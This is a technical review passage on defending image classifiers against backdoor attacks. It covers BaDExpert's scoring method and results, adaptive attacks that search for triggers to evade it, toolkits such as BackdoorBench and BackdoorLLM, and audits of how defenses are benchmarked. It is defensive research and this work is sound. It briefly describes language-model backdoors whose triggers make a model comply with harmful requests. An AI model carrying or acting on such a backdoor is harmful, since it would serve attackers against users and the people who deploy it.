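Confusion Training needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a finished model. BaDExpert uses a related idea without needing that data. Xie and colleagues found that briefly training a backdoored model on mislabeled clean images makes it lose its ability to classify normal images well before it loses the backdoor.

The defender copies the suspect model $\mathcal{M}$ and shifts every label in the reserved clean set to the next class, with the last class becoming the first. Training the copy for one pass over these mislabeled images, at a low learning rate, turns it into the "backdoor expert" $\mathcal{B}$. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, while its ASR hardly changed.

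The result depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At ten times the usual rate, the copy lost the backdoor as well. The developers of SEAM, an earlier defense that also trains on mislabeled images, had reported that this training removes both abilities. Xie and colleagues think a higher learning rate explains the difference.

The defender then trains a second copy, $\mathcal{M}'$, on the same clean images with their correct labels. This weakens the backdoor but keeps most of the normal ability, so the two copies have opposite strengths.

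When an input $x$ arrives, the original model gives its prediction $\tilde{y} = \mathcal{M}(x)$. The defender looks up how much confidence each copy assigns to that same class, and computes

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{\text{Conf}_{\mathcal{M}'}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\text{Conf}_{\mathcal{B}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}.$$

A low score means the input probably contains the trigger, so the defender rejects it. If the model correctly labels an ordinary speed limit sign, the correctly trained copy might assign 90% confidence to "speed limit" and the backdoor expert 10%, for a score of 9. For a stop sign with a yellow square, the figures might be 10% and 95%, for a score of about 0.1.

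If both confidences were accurate probabilities, this ratio would be the best possible test, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Neural networks' confidences are rarely that accurate, so the experiments use a modified score. Writing $c'$ for the confidence of $\mathcal{M}'$ and $c_{\mathcal{B}}$ for that of the expert, it is

$$\min\left\{ \frac{c'}{\gamma\, c_{\mathcal{B}}},\ \frac{1 - c_{\mathcal{B}}}{(\gamma - c')^{+}} \right\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

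where the plus sign keeps the denominator above zero. The second term catches triggered inputs on which $\mathcal{M}'$ still partly responds to the backdoor. With $c_{\mathcal{B}} = 0.99$ and $c' = 0.3$, for example, the plain ratio is 0.30 but the modified score is 0.05.

#### Results

Xie and colleagues tested BaDExpert against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean inputs. The average ASR fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, with rejected inputs counted as failed attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.3%. Nearly all of that loss comes from the threshold, because rejected clean inputs count as errors.

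The average AUROC was 99.0%. AUROC measures how well a score separates triggered inputs from clean ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best of the other detectors, SCALE-UP, averaged 83.5%. Among the defenses that repair the model, NAD came closest on ASR with an average of 6.7%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points.

Input-Aware Dynamic was the hardest of the twelve attacks to stop and still had an ASR of 16.3% against BaDExpert. BaDExpert also cut the ASR of the group's own 2022 attack on already trained weights from 99.9% to 0.4%. Results on GTSRB and ImageNet were at least as good, with an average AUROC of 100.0% over seven attacks on GTSRB.

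BaDExpert needs enough clean images to work well. Against the Blend attack, its AUROC fell from 99.2% with 2,000 images to 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100. At 100 images, SCALE-UP did better, with 79.8%.

#### Attackers who know the defense

The adaptive attacks from the latent separability paper had little effect on BaDExpert, which had an AUROC of 99.6% against Adaptive-Blend and 99.2% against Adaptive-Patch. These results are a useful check, but the attacks were designed to evade clustering, which BaDExpert doesn't use.

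The AUROC was lower, at 92.3%, for "natural" backdoors, which are triggers an attacker finds in a model trained only on clean data. These triggers rely on features the model learned for its normal task, much as the Narcissus trigger does, so a test against Narcissus would be informative for BaDExpert too.

Xie and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against BaDExpert. The attacker builds their own backdoor expert, then searches for a new trigger that fools the original model but not the expert. BaDExpert's AUROC against this attack is 87.0% in the main results, but that figure is an average over eight settings of the search, and a real attacker would choose the best one. In the most effective setting, the new trigger had an ASR of 94.5% before the defense, and BaDExpert's AUROC was 57.2%, close to chance.

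The 87.0% also applies only to a model backdoored with BadNets. With a Blend backdoor, the average was 57.6% and the lowest value was 36.4%, at which triggered inputs tended to look cleaner than clean ones. The attack success rate in that setting was 96.7%.

Xie and colleagues note that the attacker needs a more visible trigger to do this. The added visibility seems modest, since the triggers in both of these settings amount to about 60 fully covered pixels out of 1,024, roughly the size of the 8 × 8 patch in the ordinary Trojan attack. BaDExpert therefore protects much better against an attacker who doesn't expect it than against one who does.

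## Comparable toolkits and the limits of their benchmarks

Most of the results described so far come from one group's code. Other groups maintain toolkits for the same kind of experiment, and a defense can look strong in one toolkit and weak in another.

### What each toolkit offers

In their 2023 comparison of six toolkits, Mercier and colleagues counted 13 attacks in backdoor-toolbox, more than in any of the others, and 10 defenses. The table below uses their counts for backdoor-toolbox, TrojanZoo, OpenBackdoor and Backdoor Pony, and newer counts from the projects' own pages and papers for the rest.

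| Toolkit | Data | How a user works with it | Attacks | Defenses | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| backdoor-toolbox | Images | Command-line scripts | 13 | 10 | March 2023 |
| TrojanZoo | Images | Command line | 8 | 14 | March 2023 |
| BackdoorBox | Images | Python classes | 14 | 11 | November 2025 |
| BackdoorBench | Images | Code, plus a website with results and models | 20 | 32 | August 2025 |
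| Backdoor Pony | Images, text, audio, graphs | Graphical interface in a browser | 6 | 5 | March 2023 |
| OpenBackdoor | Text | Python code | 12 | 4 | March 2023 |
| BackdoorMBTI | Images, text, audio, video and others | Python package | 19 being added | At least 6 | December 2024 (attacks) |
| BackdoorLLM | Text from large language models | Scripts and a browser demo | 8 | 7 | 2025 |

The counts are only a rough guide. BackdoorBench lists the STRIP defense twice, once for filtering training data and once for use on a running model. BackdoorBox lists fine-tuning and pruning separately, while backdoor-toolbox lists their combination, Fine-Pruning, as one defense. The count for backdoor-toolbox is also old, and adding NAD, Confusion Training and BaDExpert would bring it to 13 if the group removed nothing.

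BackdoorBench has grown the most. It had 8 attacks and 9 defenses in 2022. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a January preprint, reports 16 attacks and 27 defenses, and the journal version that Wu, Chen and colleagues published in August 2025 reports 20 and 32. The public code may lag behind the paper, since a later audit that used a July 2025 copy refers to 16 attacks.

BackdoorBox is probably the most convenient toolkit for running a backdoor attack inside one's own program. Each attack is an object that can return the poisoned dataset or the infected model, and it accepts the user's own images. BackdoorBox has no user manual, so people have to learn it from example files. TrojanZoo suits research on inspecting finished models better, because several of its defenses, such as ABS and TABOR, scan a model for a backdoor.

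Backdoor Pony suits teaching. The user picks a dataset, an attack and a defense from menus, and gets plots of the results. Entering several values for a setting runs all of them. But only two of its six attacks work on images.

The remaining toolkits mostly serve different research. OpenBackdoor covers text classifiers, while BackdoorLLM covers models that generate text, where a trigger might make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BackdoorLLM* entry, describes attacks that poison a model's training data, edit its weights or steer its internal states. BackdoorMBTI is the natural choice for comparing a defense across several kinds of data, but its developers still list low accuracy in video training as a bug to fix.

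### BackdoorBench's leaderboard

BackdoorBench is the closest alternative to backdoor-toolbox, and its main advantage is that many of the experiments have already been run. In their 2022 paper, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested each of 8 attacks against 9 defenses and once with no defense as a baseline. They repeated these tests for every combination of 5 poison rates, 4 datasets and 5 networks, for a total of 8,000 evaluations, including 800 baselines.

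The later version has 11,492 evaluations, covering 12 attacks, 16 defenses, 5 poison rates, 4 datasets and 4 networks. Every combination of these would make 15,360 evaluations, so about a quarter are missing. A public leaderboard shows the results, and users can download the poisoned data and trained models behind them. Someone with a new defense can therefore test it on the same backdoored models that were used to test the existing defenses.

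Neither the Princeton group's papers nor the comparison by Mercier and colleagues mentions a leaderboard for backdoor-toolbox. To compare defenses, users have to run them themselves or copy figures from the group's papers. BackdoorBox's page still lists its benchmark as "coming soon".

BackdoorBench also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Unlike ASR, it shows whether a defense has restored the right answer. For example, a defense might stop a model from classifying a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", only for the model to classify it as "yield" instead. The ASR would be zero, even though the car still wouldn't stop. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that restoring the right answer was harder on datasets with more classes.

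Another of the paper's measures, the defense effectiveness rate (DER), combines ASR and clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall in that quantity after the defense. The earlier BadNets example, in which Spectral Signatures cut the ASR from 99.9% to 1.3% and clean accuracy by 0.1 points, would score 0.99. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. But a defense that makes a ten-class model answer at random can score slightly more. If the ASR falls from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 93% to 10%, the DER is 0.535. It is safer to read the two underlying numbers.

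### Why the same method scores differently

Poison rate is probably the biggest source of disagreement between the benchmarks. The Princeton experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly use 150 poison samples. BackdoorBox's BadNets example uses 2,500 (5%), and BackdoorBench uses between 50 and 5,000.

These choices can change which type of defense looks best. Wu and colleagues found that for Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which filter the data, the ASR after the defense mostly rose with the poison rate, probably because more poison samples got through. For Fine-Pruning, NAD and other defenses that fine-tune the model on clean images, the ASR rose at first and then fell sharply. Their explanation is that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more and disrupts the backdoor. With one clean-label attack, the model correctly classified 99% of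 the images reserved for fine-tuning at a 5% poison rate, but only 92% at 10%. This supports the Princeton group's explanation that Fine-Pruning did poorly because their poison rates were low.

In *TARE*, an audit of how researchers score backdoor defenses, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) report very different results for fine-tuning against BadNets in two setups. In BackdoorBench, with 10% poison, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 1.5% and brought it below 5% in all eleven runs. In their own setup, with 5% poison and a slightly different network, the average ASR stayed at 37%, and only one run in eight got below 5%. The poison rate, network and code all differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

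The choice of network itself affects a defense's measured performance, as SPECTRE's results with ResNet-20 and ResNet18 suggested, and so does the amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, the toolbox reserves 2,000 test images, whereas BackdoorBench gives its fine-tuning defenses 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. That difference is small, but some papers differ by much more. Xu and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning lowered the accuracy of a model with no backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by only 0.28 points with all of it.

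Data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips images during training, can also affect an attack. A crop may cut off a trigger patch in the corner, and a flip moves it to the other side. The 2022 BackdoorBench experiments omitted augmentation to measure the effects of each attack and defense fairly. With this basic training, one network reached 93.9% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7%, so a drop of a few points after a defense means different things for the two models.

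Toolkits can also use the same name for different attacks. BackdoorBox's developers rewrite every method to fit a common structure, and they label their version of Refool as simplified. In one of their examples, "Blended" is a 3 × 3 patch at 20% opacity in the corner of a 224 × 224 image. In backdoor-toolbox, Blend covers the whole image. BackdoorBench classifies WaNet as an attack that controls training, while BackdoorBox lists it as poison-only.

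#### A setting that made defenses look free

Xu and colleagues' main finding is that BackdoorBench trains three attacks, WaNet, Input-Aware Dynamic and BPP, without ever lowering the learning rate. Training normally ends with a period at a low rate, when the weights settle and accuracy improves. For most attacks, BackdoorBench lowers the rate gradually over 100 passes through the data. For these three, the first reduction is scheduled for pass 100, when training is already over. BackdoorBench kept the schedule from the attacks' original code, which runs for 600 to 1,000 passes, but shortened the run to 100.

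The resulting models are undertrained, so defenses that include further training improve their accuracy. This makes it look as if removing the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy, or even raises it. To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They also applied the defenses to a "twin" of each model, trained the same way but with almost no poisoned data and no working backdoor.

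| Twin of | Learning rate | Accuracy before defense | Average change after defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet model | Constant (as shipped) | 91.5% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet model | Gradually lowered | 94.2% | −0.78 points |
| BadNets model | Gradually lowered (as shipped) | 93.7% | −0.50 points |
| BadNets model | Constant | 91.1% | +2.08 points |

The averages cover fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD. The accuracy gain depends on the training schedule, regardless of the attack, and it appears even when there is no backdoor to remove. DER does not show this problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as zero.

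Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defenses and cite BackdoorBench, and concluded that two of them rely on these undertrained models to claim that a defense doesn't reduce accuracy. The undertraining hardly affects how defenses rank against a single attack, since they all start from the same model. With WaNet's schedule corrected, 3 of 28 pairs of defenses swapped places, and none of those differences was consistent across runs. The leaderboard is therefore still useful for comparing defenses against one attack, but less useful for comparing accuracy losses across attacks.

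Xu and colleagues ran their experiments in BackdoorBench, BackdoorBox and their own code, so they did not measure this effect in backdoor-toolbox. The toolbox probably avoids it in its usual CIFAR-10 setup, because it trains for 200 epochs and its unpoisoned ResNet18 reaches 94.1% accuracy, close to that of the properly trained models in the audit.

### A review of 183 defense papers

The broadest study of these problems is a November 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, in *SoK*. They collected 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences, and recorded how each defense was tested. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defenses, five attacks, four networks and poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K.

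According to the review, over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. The conclusion says that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the review's finding that most papers use three datasets. The introduction's weaker wording, which omits "only", is more believable.

The review is also inconsistent about adaptive attacks. According to its introduction, researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them, but about 58% of the papers in its data consider such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). A better-supported criticism is that many of these tests may be too easy. The details of such tests matter, since BaDExpert did far worse against an adaptive attack's best setting than against its average one.

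Only 9 of the 183 papers measure how stealthy their attacks are, and only about 5% report running time. Most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a model without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues needed that comparison to expose the learning-rate problem.

In the review's experiments, most defenses did much worse on harder datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift kept the attack success rate at or below about 1% while preserving useful accuracy. NAD and several others reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they are. In practice, a defender with a reserved clean set would notice the lost accuracy and try other settings. The results are strong evidence that the defaults don't transfer, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work on large datasets.

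A single run can also easily rank two defenses in the wrong order, because results vary by chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

#### A poor result for BaDExpert

In the review, the average attack success rate against the defense BaDExpert on CIFAR-100 was 66.8% at a 0.5% poison rate and 98.7% at 20%. Xie and colleagues had reported 5.1% on CIFAR-10.

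Part of the gap may come from the default settings, because BaDExpert depends on a learning rate that destroys the model's normal ability but leaves the backdoor intact. The right rate could well be different for 100 classes or for a vision transformer, which was one of the networks in the review.

The two papers may also count rejected inputs differently. Xie and colleagues treat a rejected input as a failed attack. Abad and colleagues write that with other filtering defenses, backdoors remain active on "the non-filtered samples", which suggests that they may calculate the ASR only on inputs that get through. BaDExpert's clean accuracy of 80% to 82% was the highest of any defense in that comparison, which is consistent with leaving out rejected inputs. If they were left out, a detector that caught nearly every triggered input could still have a high ASR on the few it missed. The result justifies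 testing BaDExpert on CIFAR-100 before relying on it, but doesn't establish how well the method works there.

### How backdoor-toolbox compares

The toolbox has some of the faults the review describes. Its standard experiments use two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and the models are mostly convolutional networks. ImageNet needs separate scripts. Only four of the 13 attacks on the 2023 list are clean-label (CL, SIG, Sleeper Agent and Refool). The list omits Narcissus. It also omits Grond, an attack that Abad and colleagues describe as stealthy in the image, the latent representations and the weights.

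Backdoor-toolbox does better in other respects. The group's instructions give running times, and its 2023 paper tests cleansers on unpoisoned data. The low poison rates make the tests harder for many defenses. The toolbox also includes attacks that are stealthy in different ways. According to the review, Adaptive-Blend is hard to find in latent representations but visible in the image, while the reverse is true of WaNet.

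The adaptive attacks are useful for testing any defense that relies on latent separability, but they don't replace an attack designed for the defense being tested. For example, Adaptive-Patch isn't designed to evade a detector based on image frequencies, so a researcher who tests such a detector against it learns little about how the detector would perform against a determined attacker.

### Use by other researchers

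Other toolkits have adopted the group's attacks more than its defenses. BackdoorBox includes Adaptive-Patch and BackdoorBench includes Adaptive-Blend, so researchers can run either attack without backdoor-toolbox. Neither project lists Confusion Training or BaDExpert among its defenses.

There is less evidence that other groups use the toolbox itself. *PSBD* took four of its baseline defenses from the toolbox in 2024. Abad and colleagues probably also used it for their 2025 review, since they write that they worked from the official code for each defense, and the *BaDExpert* paper gives backdoor-toolbox as the location of its code.
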